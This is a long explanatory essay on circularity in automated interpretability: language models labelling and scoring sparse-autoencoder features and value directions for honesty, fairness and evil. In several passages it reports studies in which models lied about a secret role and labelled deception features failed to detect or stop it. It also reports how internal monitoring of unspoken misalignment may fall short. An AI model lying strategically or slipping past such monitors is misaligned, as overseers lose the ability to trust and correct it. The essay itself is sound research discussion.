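# Circularity when language models explain the values represented in language models

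## Background: how language models are used to explain features

Automated interpretability uses one language model (the explainer) to describe in ordinary words what the internal parts of another (the target model) respond to. Researchers began doing this at scale in 2023 and have since described millions of internal parts. Some of these descriptions concern moral matters such as honesty, harm, fairness and deception. The explainer's own moral concepts and expectations can influence these descriptions, and the model that checks them often has the same concepts and expectations. It is therefore unclear how much such a description reflects the target model and how much it reflects the explainer. This is much less of a problem for descriptions of commas or place names.

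### Activations, neurons and features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers called an activation. Anything the model computes about the token and its context, and then uses to predict what comes next, has to pass through these activations.

A single neuron is the natural place to start looking for meaning in a language model. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey of the field, defines a neuron as one of the intermediate numbers inside a layer's feed-forward block and counts it as firing when its value is positive. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they fire on unrelated kinds of text. One neuron might fire on both legal contracts and descriptions of birdsong, in which case no short description fits it.

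The usual explanation is superposition. On a flat sheet of paper, only two directions can be at right angles to each other, but a space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of directions that are almost at right angles. A model can therefore represent far more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, spread across many neurons. As a result, each neuron takes part in many concepts. Superposition is still a hypothesis, but if it is right, a direction is a better unit to study than a neuron. Researchers use "feature" for any unit they treat as carrying one meaning, such as a neuron, a direction or a unit of a sparse autoencoder.

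A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on the target model's activations in order to find such directions. It takes in an activation $\mathbf{x}$ and has to rebuild it from a few items out of a large learned set:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the rebuilt activation, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the strength of that feature on this token, which is zero or positive. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total feature activity, so nearly all the $f_i$ are zero on any one token. Researchers hope that each of the few active features stands for something a person could name.

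Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model Anthropic released in March of that year. Their three SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which is enough to be useful but can leave up to 35% unexplained. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, so only about 12 million were active in that sample.

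SAE training involves no concepts or names, so someone had to look at the texts that activate feature 805,282 in the largest of these SAEs to find out that it fires on mentions of Rwanda. The texts that activate a feature may share a subject or a surface property such as spelling. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) gives the example of a feature that fires on "integral" and "algebra", which suggests mathematics, and another that fires on "freind" and "adress", which suggests typing errors. It also describes features that seem to track a concept but have arbitrary exceptions where a different feature fires instead.

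### Collecting texts, writing a label, scoring it

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version of the procedure that now produces most feature names. They first ran 10 million tokens of text through the target models and recorded where each SAE feature activated. For each feature, they gave 40 snippets of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked, to an explainer model, Llama 3.1 70B, which wrote a short description called the label. In their worked example, the snippets include "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", and the label describes words for directional movement, often a return or reversal.

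The last step tests the label. Another language model, or another copy of the same one, acts as the scorer: it receives the label and a mixture of snippets, and predicts which snippets activate the feature. A good label should let the scorer separate the activating snippets from the rest, and the score measures how well it does so. Methods differ in whether the scorer judges whole passages or single tokens, and in how they turn its answers into a number.

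The explainer's instructions can be very brief. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), the explainer is given the ten sequences that activate a feature most strongly and is asked what concept or pattern the feature detects. The answer is limited to one or two sentences, or to ten words in one condition. The question presupposes that there is a concept or pattern to find.

Researchers use language models to explain features because there are too many for people to explain by hand. Kim and colleagues put the typical SAE at between 16,384 and 262,144 features, while studies that rely on people reading the texts usually cover around a hundred. Paulo and colleagues estimated that their setup could label a million features for $200. Once the features are labelled, researchers can search an SAE by keyword. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes its automatic labels as a kind of "variable name",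 which is a good comparison because a label, like a variable name, can be inaccurate.

The procedure dates from May 2023, when *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model. The team explained individual neurons because SAEs for language models were not yet widely used. According to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), the team ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL, and GPT-4 explained each neuron from the 20 texts that activated it most strongly. GPT-4 also scored each explanation by using it alone to predict the neuron's activity token by token.

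In its announcement, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons but reported that the vast majority scored poorly. Just over 1,000, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4's explanations were worse than those people wrote, and the technique performed worse on larger target models. The explanations also described only the text that makes a neuron fire, not the neuron's effect on the model's output. OpenAI gave dishonesty as an example of something the method was still far from being able to reveal.

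In a 2023 experiment, researchers searched GPT-2 XL for directions that GPT-4 could explain, because many individual neurons could not be explained well. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction so that its real activity came closer to what the scorer had predicted from the explanation, and repeated the process. In the layer they tested, the average score rose to 0.718, against 0.147 for that layer's neurons. The resulting labels do fit their directions, but the search selected for directions that GPT-4 could describe, so a high score is weak evidence that GPT-2 XL organises its own processing along those directions.

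Explainers have improved greatly since then, and researchers now mostly explain SAE features rather than neurons. Language models still both write the labels and score them.

### Asking a model to read the activation itself

A second method does not require collecting example texts. It uses a verbalizer, a language model that receives another model's activations as input and describes them in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalizers to answer free-form questions. They run the target model on a prompt and copy its activations. The verbalizer's prompt contains a row of placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as whether the sentiment is positive. Early in the verbalizer's processing, they add the copied activations at the placeholder positions, rescaled to match the size of the activations already there. The verbalizer then answers as it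 would any other prompt.

The explainer model has to learn to use activations, which are an unusual input for a language model. Its training set contained about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the target model's standing instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks that required predicting the words just before or after the position the activation came from.

One test used 20 versions of the model Gemma 2 9B, each trained to help a user guess a secret word without ever saying it. The prompts did not contain the word, so the verbalizer could not copy it from them. The verbalizer named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. This is far from reliable, but it shows that a verbalizer can sometimes extract information that is not in the target's input text.

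Often, though, the text does contain the answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that a verbalizer may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and then answer from the reconstruction. If the question is whether a passage involves unfairness, an answer reached this way is the verbalizer's own classification of the passage. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a newer kind of verbalizer, the natural language autoencoder, whose training rewards descriptions from which a second model can rebuild the activation.

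A feature's label is supposed to hold wherever that feature fires, whereas a verbalizer describes particular activations from one prompt.

### A feature labelled "honesty"

In an invented example, an SAE for a chat model contains a feature whose strongest activating texts include a witness taking an oath and a customer praising a mechanic who admitted that a repair was unnecessary. The explainer writes the label "honesty". Given only that label, the scorer correctly identifies nine in ten of the new passages that activate the feature. An auditor later searches the labels, finds this one, and notices that the feature is active while the model answers a question about its own mistakes.

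The label "honesty" on a feature does not establish that the model is being honest, or that something in it favours honesty, and the feature's inactivity during a later answer does not establish that the model is lying. All the evidence so far concerns passages, most of them by human writers, in which honesty comes up. A feature for admissions of fault or for praise of someone's character might activate on many of the same passages, and an explainer could easily have labelled either one "honesty". Even if the label describes the texts correctly, a model can process the subject of honesty while saying something false.

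Real features have the same ambiguity. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that its researchers describe as representing openness and honesty. They tested it by asking the model to forget a word, which a model of this design cannot do while the word is still in the conversation. By default, the model replied that it had forgotten the word. When the researchers artificially held the feature at a high value, the model answered accurately instead. This shows that the feature can affect the model's output, which could not have been established just by collecting texts that activate it. However, this was a single case study, and the model also revealed the word and explained that it could not forget when the researchers held high a different feature, for internal conflicts and dilemmas. Templeton and colleagues themselves warned against inferring much from the existence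 of such features, since knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) adapted a party game so that the model holds a secret role and can win by lying about it. All 38 models they tested lied at least once. The researchers then examined public SAE features with automatic labels mentioning deception in Google's Gemma model. Features with labels such as "deception and manipulation" stayed inactive during most of the lies, while one for secrecy in interactions fired reliably. In Llama 3.3 70B, turning the supposed deception features all the way down did not stop the lying, although doing the same to a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

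The study is preliminary, with between 2 and 30 trials of the game per model. DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that the labels may be wrong or that SAEs may miss whatever produces strategic lying. The labels may also accurately describe the texts that activate the features, since there is no obvious reason to expect a feature that fires on stories of betrayal to fire when the model itself lies in a board game.

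Mistakes of this sort matter more now than when labels were mainly a research convenience. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. The team now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and one of its main subjects is monitoring misalignment that models do not put into words. Until recently, people could often read a model's written reasoning to find out why it had acted as it did. Lindsey expects this to become less dependable as models reason more internally. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

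A detector can monitor activations without using language, because it can just output a number. Describing what an unspoken thought was about takes words, and in these methods the words come from an explainer or a verbalizer. There is no transcript to check the words against. Kim and colleagues call this setup "self-referential", because language models both write the explanations and evaluate them, and nobody has a list of correct answers for the features of a real model. Feldhus and Kopf raise the related doubt that a high score may reflect the scorer's own skill at matching patterns rather than a good description.

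Circularity occurs when a label and the test it passes depend on the same assumptions of the explainer, so passing the test adds little evidence about the target model.

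## What a value label claims, and where the explainer's own views can enter

To judge whether a test supports a label, we have to know what the label means. The label "Rwanda" is fairly clear, but a feature labelled "fairness" might mark texts about fairness, mark approval of something as fair, or help make the model act fairly. A feature can do any one of these without the others, so each claim needs its own evidence.

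### What "fairness" can mean

On the most modest reading, the feature represents a value concept, meaning that it fires when a text is about fairness. A report on a pay dispute and a child's complaint about bedtime are both about fairness, whatever the people in them think. To support this reading, researchers need to show that the feature fires on such texts in many wordings, including some without the word "fair", and stays inactive on texts that only look similar, such as reports of court cases in which nobody raises fairness.

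A feature represents an evaluative stance if it marks approval or disapproval. Researchers can test for this with pairs of texts that have the same subject and opposite verdicts, such as two accounts of one inheritance, where one narrator calls the division fair and the other calls it unfair. A feature that fires equally on both does not represent the stance. If it fires on only one, it may still be tracking the narrator's opinion, which a model has to represent in order to predict the text. To show that the stance is the model's own, researchers need cases where the model's answers contradict the verdict in the text.

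A feature reflects a disposition toward fairness if it helps cause the model to act in line with fairness. To test this, researchers have to change the feature's activity and see whether the model's decisions change, such as how it divides a bonus when the prompt doesn't mention fairness. A change in what the model talks about is not enough. When Anthropic's researchers amplified a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model talked about the bridge obsessively. Amplifying a feature for the concept of fairness could likewise make a model talk more about fairness without changing how it divides bonuses.

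The philosopher David Chalmers discusses these kinds of evidence in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Most theories of what an internal state represents appeal to information, meaning what typically causes the state, or to use, meaning what the state goes on to cause. Theories based on information work well for perception, as with a neuron that detects edges, but less well for abstract concepts, such as Chalmers's examples of addition and democracy. Theories based on use handle abstract concepts better but often leave several interpretations open. Fairness is much more like democracy than like an edge, but the standard labelling procedure gathers evidence only about what causes a state.

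### How a concept gets read as a disposition

Explainers mostly write modest labels. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, lists a random sample of 25 labels for features of Google's Gemma 2 2B. Twelve of them begin with "references to" or "terms related to", and none of the 25 attributes an attitude or a tendency to the model. (One reads "negative values associated with companies or medical interventions", which could be about numbers below zero or about bad opinions.)

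Shortening such labels can mislead readers even if nobody writes anything false. "References to fair treatment in lending" might become "fairness" in a search index and "the model's fairness feature" in a report. A reader of the report might then take the feature's activity as a sign that the model was trying to be fair.

In one of Chalmers's examples, an AI system might believe that members of some group are often denied loans, or it might have the goal of denying them loans. The same concepts could be active in both cases. A list of active concepts leaves out how they combine into a proposition. For example, *kill* and *humans* are both active whether the system represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". The list also leaves out the system's attitude to the proposition, which could be a belief, a goal, a probability or a supposition. An SAE mostly provides only the list. Chalmers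 describes one method that recovers whole propositions, such as that Greg lives in Italy, but it works in a small artificial world and only for belief-like states.

As with the honesty feature, an auditor who finds a fairness feature active while a model screens loan applications cannot tell whether the model is applying a standard of fairness, predicting that a regulator will mention one, or working out how to look fair.

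People can also make the opposite mistake. Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature that its researchers associate with sycophancy, but Chalmers points out that a system can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy. A feature that is active while the model flatters someone looks more like a disposition or character trait than a concept. By the same reasoning, a feature that helps make a model treat people fairly might never activate on texts about fairness, so a keyword search of the labels would miss it.

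### Where the explainer's concepts enter

The explainer's views can affect the result at five points: the choice of texts, the writing of contrast examples, the label, the score, and the summary of many labels.

The choice of texts comes first because researchers can only see a feature fire on passages they include. If a language model generates or filters the passages "about fairness", its idea of fairness determines which ones are used. If they cover tax policy and court rulings but not whose turn it is to fetch water, some features will look narrower than they are and others won't appear at all.

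Contrast examples are texts written in opposing pairs, such as fair and unfair treatment, which researchers use to look for the direction in activation space that separates them. This method needs a correct answer for every text. Chalmers makes this point about probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. He describes an experiment in which researchers trained a network on the board game Othello, then trained probes to recover from its activations which squares held black tiles. The correct answers came from the board. When the researchers altered the activations as if a tile had changed colour, the network's moves changed accordingly. Fairness has no equivalent of the board, so when a language model writes the fair and unfair examples, its own judgements are used as the correct answers.

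To label a feature, the explainer has to judge what the activating texts have in common. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Claude interpreted features of a Claude model. Chalmers calls it "somewhat questionable" to rely on Claude's own analysis of the texts and pictures to settle what a feature means. Explainers make mistakes even on plain subjects. Grindrod discusses a feature from an early SAE whose automatic label describes physical actions involving force or effort. Its strongest examples include "eyes fluttered shut" and "her nostrils flared", neither of which takes much effort, and Grindrod suggests that the feature really fires on verbs that take a body part. Anyone who reads these examples can see that the label fits poorly, but if a label were "fairness", two careful readers could disagree about whether it fits the same examples.

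Grindrod argues by analogy that the explainer can't assume every feature has a meaning just because the features together rebuild the model's activations. Suppose we print every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns. Many columns will be duplicates, and we can rebuild many words from them, but a column that several words share comes from how the words are printed and has nothing to do with what they mean.

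The scorer, which has only the label to go on, then has to interpret the word "fairness" with its own concept.

Finally, people usually want a summary, such as that a model has 300 features for harm and 20 for fairness. If a language model sorts the thousands of labels into categories, its sorting determines where harm ends and unfairness begins. The counts also depend on the size of the SAE. Grindrod notes that one early SAE had only 4,096 features, while the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million, and that larger SAEs have problems with duplicated features. A higher count of harm features may mean only that the SAE split the subject more finely.

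### When a shared concept removes evidence

An explainer needs a concept of fairness to recognise a text about fairness, and people need a similar concept to understand the label. There is nothing wrong with this, since two botanists who both know what an oak is can still check each other's identifications. The problem arises when the explainer and the scorer share a partial or mistaken concept, because the test then doesn't reveal the flaw.

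Suppose a feature fires on equal division, such as siblings splitting a cake or partners splitting profits equally. The explainer treats fairness as equal shares and labels the feature "fairness". One test passage describes a firm where the best salesperson gets the largest bonus and everyone agrees that this is fair. The feature stays inactive because nothing was divided equally. If the scorer counts reward for results as fair, it predicts that the feature fires, and the label's score falls. If the scorer also treats fairness as equal shares, it predicts that the feature stays inactive, and the label's score rises. The label is equally misleading in both cases, because most readers will take it to cover the bonus.

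The size of the effect is easiest to see with numbers, which are purely illustrative here. Take 1,000 labels, of which 700 are right, so that a label has a 0.70 chance of being right before any test. A right label passes with probability 0.90. If the scorer is independent of the explainer, a wrong label passes with probability 0.20. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a label which passed is right:

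$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{pass}) = \frac{0.70 \times 0.90}{0.70 \times 0.90 + 0.30 \times 0.20} = \frac{0.63}{0.69} \approx 0.91$$

Now suppose the scorer shares the explainer's error and passes wrong labels with probability 0.80:

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{pass}) = \frac{0.63}{0.63 + 0.30 \times 0.80} = \frac{0.63}{0.87} \approx 0.72$$

The test raises the probability that the label is right only from 0.70 to 0.72, so it is hardly worth running. Whatever the starting probability, a pass from the independent scorer multiplies the odds that the label is right by 0.90/0.20, or 4.5, while a pass from the other scorer multiplies them by 0.90/0.80, or 1.125.

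The scorer that repeats the explainer's mistakes is less informative, but it passes 870 of the 1,000 labels, while the independent scorer passes only 690. A team that reported just its pass rate would therefore appear to have improved its labels by switching to the less informative scorer. If that scorer passes the same wrong labels every time, running it ten times leaves a passing label's chance of being right at 0.72. Its failures are also less informative, because a label that fails still has a 0.54 chance of being right, compared with 0.23 for the independent scorer.

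In this example, a label is right if it accurately describes the texts that activate the feature. Even a score of 0.91 would be no evidence that the feature makes the model act fairly.

### Epistemic circularity

Philosophers have studied the same structure in arguments about perception. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asks how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable. The simplest way is a track-record argument, which takes a large sample of perceptual beliefs and finds that, say, 97% are true. But to check someone's belief that there is a goldfinch outside the window, one has to look out of the window, look at a photograph or read an instrument. Alston calls the argument epistemically circular because anyone who accepts its premises is already relying on perception in practice. It is not logically circular, as "p, therefore p" is, because its premises do not include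 its conclusion.

Alston holds that if people can be justified in believing what they see without first proving that sight is reliable, then its track record can justify the conclusion that it is. But the argument cannot rationally persuade someone who really doubts perception, since that person will also doubt the premises. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* quotes Alston's later remark that a crystal-ball gazer can also say that if gazing is reliable, its record will show it. Such an argument therefore does not help someone decide which sources to trust.

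The encyclopedia also retells Jonathan Vogel's story of Roxanne, who has never checked whether her fuel gauge works. When it reads "F", she believes on that basis that the tank is full, and notes that the gauge was right this time. After many repetitions, without ever looking in the tank, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. A study in which one model writes the labels and a copy of it confirms them is uncomfortably similar.

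One diagnosis of Roxanne's mistake is that she would have reached the same conclusion if the gauge had been broken. Alvin Goldman adds a qualification. If eyesight made random errors, people would notice because what they saw would keep being inconsistent. They would not notice systematic errors, because those would be consistent with each other. Agreement between explainer and scorer is therefore good evidence against random errors, such as a careless reading of one set of excerpts, but poor evidence against an error that both models learned.

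Alston calls a source of belief basic if every otherwise convincing argument for its reliability has to draw on that source. Perception may well be basic in this sense, but a language model that explains features is not, so the comparison between them breaks down here. Roxanne could check her fuel gauge by putting a dipstick in the tank. Researchers can likewise change a feature and watch the target model's decisions, ask people with differing moral views to read the texts, or train a value into a model and see whether the explainer finds it. They also have reasons for doubt, such as the deception features that stayed inactive while models lied in a party game. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, once someone has a reason to distrust a source, more output from that source cannot restore the trust.

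### The principle of charity

Donald Davidson argues in *Expressing Evaluations* (1984) that interpreters cannot avoid using their own values when they interpret someone else's. He imagines an interpreter who starts out knowing nothing about a speaker's beliefs, values or language. If the speaker accepts a certain sentence whenever it rains nearby, the interpreter can conclude that the sentence probably means that it is raining, but only by assuming that rain leads them both to the same belief. Interpretation cannot begin without some assumption of this kind. Davidson calls it the principle of charity, and he extends it from beliefs to values: "I must also match up your values with mine". The values need not match in every matter, but they must match enough for the remaining differences to make sense. Davidson insists that interpreters need this common ground in order to understand someone,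 rather than discovering it afterwards.

If this is right, an explainer that reads its own values into a target model is doing what every interpreter has to do, and it would be unfair to call that a defect. It does change what counts as a finding, though. An interpreter who assumes at the outset that the target mostly shares her values, and who ends with a description on which it does, has got back what she put in. A description on which the target departs from the explainer's values is more informative, because it had to overcome that assumption. (An explainer that has absorbed a lot of fiction about sinister machines may have the opposite bias.)

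Davidson's interpreter could use only behaviour. Chalmers adapts the project to AI by adding everything researchers can know about a network, including its weights, activations and training history, and asks what attitudes follow from these facts. His ideal is a "thought log", a running list of a system's attitudes. A chess program's log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move.

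*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), a conference abstract, objects that there may be no single correct log. Several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires might fit all the evidence equally well, and the log would then depend on choices the interpreter made beforehand. The abstract gives two possible responses: giving up the view that a system's attitudes are whatever the best interpretation attributes to it, or finding stricter constraints on interpretation.

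Experiments on features are one constraint on which label an explainer can choose. If raising a feature makes the model split a bonus equally and ignore who earned it, "equal shares" fits better than "reward for merit". Some other descriptions will still fit, though. The model might value equality, or it might have learned that equal splits attract the fewest complaints, and an explainer inclined to think well of models will choose the first description. Further experiments could distinguish the two, for example by making the equal split the unpopular option, but someone has to think of the less flattering description before they can test it.

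### Do models converge on the same values?

The best reply is that the explainer's concepts may be the right ones to use. Language models learn from largely overlapping collections of human text. If that leads them to similar concepts, the explainer's idea of fairness is a good guide to the target's, which is a reason to trust the label. Davidson's theory offers some support, since he holds that people's attitudes are about the same things because the same things cause them. Researchers could also check whether the concepts are similar by comparing the nearest neighbours of "fairness" in the explainer and the target. Grindrod explains that people who work with these models treat two of them as capturing a word's meaning in the same way to the extent that the word has the same nearest neighbours in both.

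This reply is convincing for a concept like Rwanda, because nearly everyone who uses the word means the same country. It is less convincing for values, because people who share the concept of a value still disagree about how to apply it.

In *Davidson on Value and Objectivity*, Lillehammer concludes that Davidson's argument guarantees agreement only on comparatively basic values, above all formal ones such as consistency, without which nobody could make sense of an agent. Fairness and justice are far from basic in this sense, and Davidson himself concedes that they have no special role in working out what someone thinks. Lillehammer points out that communists, libertarians and the Taliban can all be said to believe in justice.

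He gives several reasons why competent users of a value concept can disagree even when they have the same facts. The criteria for applying the concept may involve values. For example, whether a compliment is right may depend on whether it will do the person good. There may also be more than one reasonable way to extend the concept to a new case. And people dispute the criteria themselves, as in arguments about income tax.

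The convergence reply therefore works best for value concepts. Two models might both classify a passage about income tax as being about fairness but give different answers about which tax is fair. The word "fairness" could still have the same nearest neighbours in both models. Agreement on the subject gives little reason to expect the same evaluative stance, and even less to expect the same disposition, particularly because companies train their models on different rules of conduct after training them on general text.

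Convergence also makes a scorer more likely to pass the explainer's mistakes, because models that learn the same concepts from the same text are likely to learn the same blind spots. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) raises a related worry that verbalizers may seem to report a target model's knowledge only because they have similar knowledge themselves. In the illustrative example, suppose that convergence raises the chance that a label is right from 0.70 to 0.85 before any test. A pass from the scorer that shares the explainer's errors then raises it to 0.86. Nearly all of the increase comes from the assumption that the models converge, not from the test.

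## Finding value directions with examples that models wrote

With contrast examples, researchers can choose a value first and then look for its direction, whereas with an SAE they find a feature first and name it afterwards. Nobody has to write a label, because researchers name the direction after the value the texts are meant to express. Whether that name is accurate depends on who wrote and sorted the texts, and in most studies of values a language model did at least one of these jobs.

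### How to compute a value direction

The usual method subtracts one average from another. Suppose $P$ is a set of responses that express security and $N$ is a set that don't. Researchers run the target model on each response $r$ and average its activations at one layer over the response's tokens, which gives $\bar{\mathbf{a}}(r)$. The direction is then

$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{r \in P}\bar{\mathbf{a}}(r) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{r \in N}\bar{\mathbf{a}}(r)$$

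Features equally common in both sets cancel out, so $\mathbf{v}$ contains whatever differs on average, which can include the length, tone, subject or author of the texts as well as security.

To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of the direction to its activations at that layer while it generates text:

$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}$$

A positive $\alpha$ should make the model express the value more, and a negative one less. Too large an $\alpha$ damages the model's other abilities, so *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) used the largest $\alpha$ that lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by less than 5 points.

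Steering can show that a direction affects the output, but a person or model still has to judge whether the new output expresses security. One language model can write the prompts, write the responses, sort them and judge the steered output. If that model represents security too narrowly, all four steps will have the same fault.

### Models as authors and judges

Researchers at Anthropic introduced persona vectors in 2025 as directions for character traits such as evil and sycophancy. A language model writes instructions that bring out the trait and instructions that suppress it. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026), the target model then answers 20 questions under five versions of each instruction. A judge model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers keep only the answers that pass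 a threshold on both scores. They then subtract the average activations for the suppressing instructions from the average for the instructions that bring out the trait. After steering, a judge scores the new answers for the same trait.

If the judge wrongly scores rude answers as evil, it will keep them as examples of evil, the direction will make the model ruder, and the judge will score the model as more evil. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the directions for evil and impoliteness changed in parallel during the training of OLMo 3, an open model. They suggest that the model's representations of the two traits may be intertwined, but a judge that scores rudeness as evil could produce the same pattern.

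The prompts also determine which version of a trait the direction captures. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the "evil" answers by four motives from a psychologist's list: harm as a means to an end, wounded pride, idealism and pleasure in cruelty. Wounded pride and idealism were rare throughout training, partly because of what the prompts asked for. The direction may therefore be poor at detecting a model that would do harm for a cause it considers good, a case a safety auditor would care about.

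Sometimes the target model refuses to write the examples. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), the open model gpt-oss-20b refused to write the positive examples when the word "evil" appeared in its instructions. With no positive examples to average, the researchers had to take the direction from a fine-tuned variant of the model.

Researchers have checked the judges in several ways. In *PERSONA* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave similar scores to the same steered responses, so the scores are unlikely to reflect one judge's quirks, but all three could share a mistake. *Neural Transparency* (2025) compared persona vectors with prompts that Haiku, a small Claude model, had written to express each trait at five levels. A good match would show that the direction matches the trait as Haiku expresses it. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and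 LLMs* (2026), Geng, Abend and colleagues had four human annotators read each of 100 responses and choose which of two opposite traits it showed. The annotators agreed with each other 76% of the time, and the judge model agreed with them 73% of the time, so for this coarse choice the judge was about as good as another person.

*Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how model-written examples can distort a value direction. Its method, ConVA, trains a linear classifier to separate activations on positive and negative texts, all written by GPT-4o, and takes the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary as the value direction. When the researchers simply asked GPT-4o for texts with and without the value of security, the positive texts were often about digital or financial security, while the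 negative ones hardly mentioned these subjects. Only 3 of the 25 most frequent words in each set appeared in both. A direction computed from these texts would partly represent the topics of computers and money.

Jin and colleagues fixed this by having GPT-4o rewrite each positive text so that the characters act on the opposite value while the scene and sentence structure stay the same. The two sets then shared 17 of their 25 most frequent words. Three people checked 200 of the texts and judged between 95% and 99% of them suitable.

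Matched pairs are an improvement, but GPT-4o's stories still determine what counts as acting on a value. Jin and colleagues also listed the vocabulary items that each direction most promotes in Llama 3 8B. For benevolence, most of them are forms or fragments of "volunteer". In the theory that supplied the values, benevolence means care for the people in one's own group, so volunteering to help strangers is an odd central example. The human check would probably not have caught this, because a reader would reasonably accept any one story about volunteering as benevolent, and the problem is visible only when the stories are read together.

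### Schwartz's circle

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values gives researchers something outside the model to compare its directions with. The theory arranges values such as security, achievement and benevolence around a circle, where neighbouring values have compatible aims and opposite values tend to conflict. The circle has four broad regions. Openness to change lies opposite conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and self-enhancement (power and achievement) lies opposite self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism, which is concern for all people and for nature). The original theory has ten values and a refined version has 19. *Beyond Independent Labels* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) says this structure has broad support across cultures, but points out that real texts often express opposed values together, for instance when someone argues for a compromise.

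Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested whether value directions in language models form the same circle. They used 20 values, the refined 19 plus one for objectivity, and sampled 200 contrast pairs for each value from a set of 26,428. For each steering method, they computed 20 directions and subtracted the average of all 20 from each one, which removes whatever they have in common. They then measured the cosine similarity of every pair, which is 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones. The theory's prediction for values $i$ and $j$ is

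$$T_{ij} = \cos(18^\circ \times k_{ij})$$

where $k_{ij}$ is the number of steps between them around the circle. Neighbours should have a similarity of about 0.95, and opposites −1. The main result is the rank correlation between measured and predicted similarities over all 190 pairs.

Four methods derive a direction from the difference between activations on positive and negative answers. The other three optimise a direction so that the model prefers the positive answers, without requiring the direction to match how the model represents the value. The table gives the correlations for Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the percentage-point gain in accuracy when the researchers steered toward a value and tested that same value.

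| Method | Qwen base | Qwen instruction-tuned | Llama base | Gain, Qwen base | Gain, Llama base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations, no steering | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 | – | – |
| SAS (difference between SAE features) | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| CAA (difference between averages) | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 11.7 | 17.6 |
| SphericalSteer (rotation toward the CAA direction) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 9.4 | 17.6 |
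| ODESteer (path set by a classifier) | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 9.7 | 6.6 |
| BiPO (optimised) | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.11 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| OPT (optimised) | 0.11 | 0.06 | −0.05 | 9.6 | 6.0 |
| COLD-Steer (optimised) | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.04 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

At the best correlation, 0.51, the circle accounts for about a quarter of the variation in how the pairs rank. Correlations were higher in larger models. With CAA, the correlation rose from 0.25 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 0.46 in the 9B one.

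Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that optimised directions can steer about as well as those found by other methods without preserving the relations between values. If so, successful steering is weak evidence that a direction represents the value it is named after. This is plausible because optimisation can produce any direction that changes the answers. But the evidence comes mostly from Qwen. On Llama, the three methods with the clearest circle also gained more than twice as much accuracy as the optimised ones.

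### The texts behind the circle

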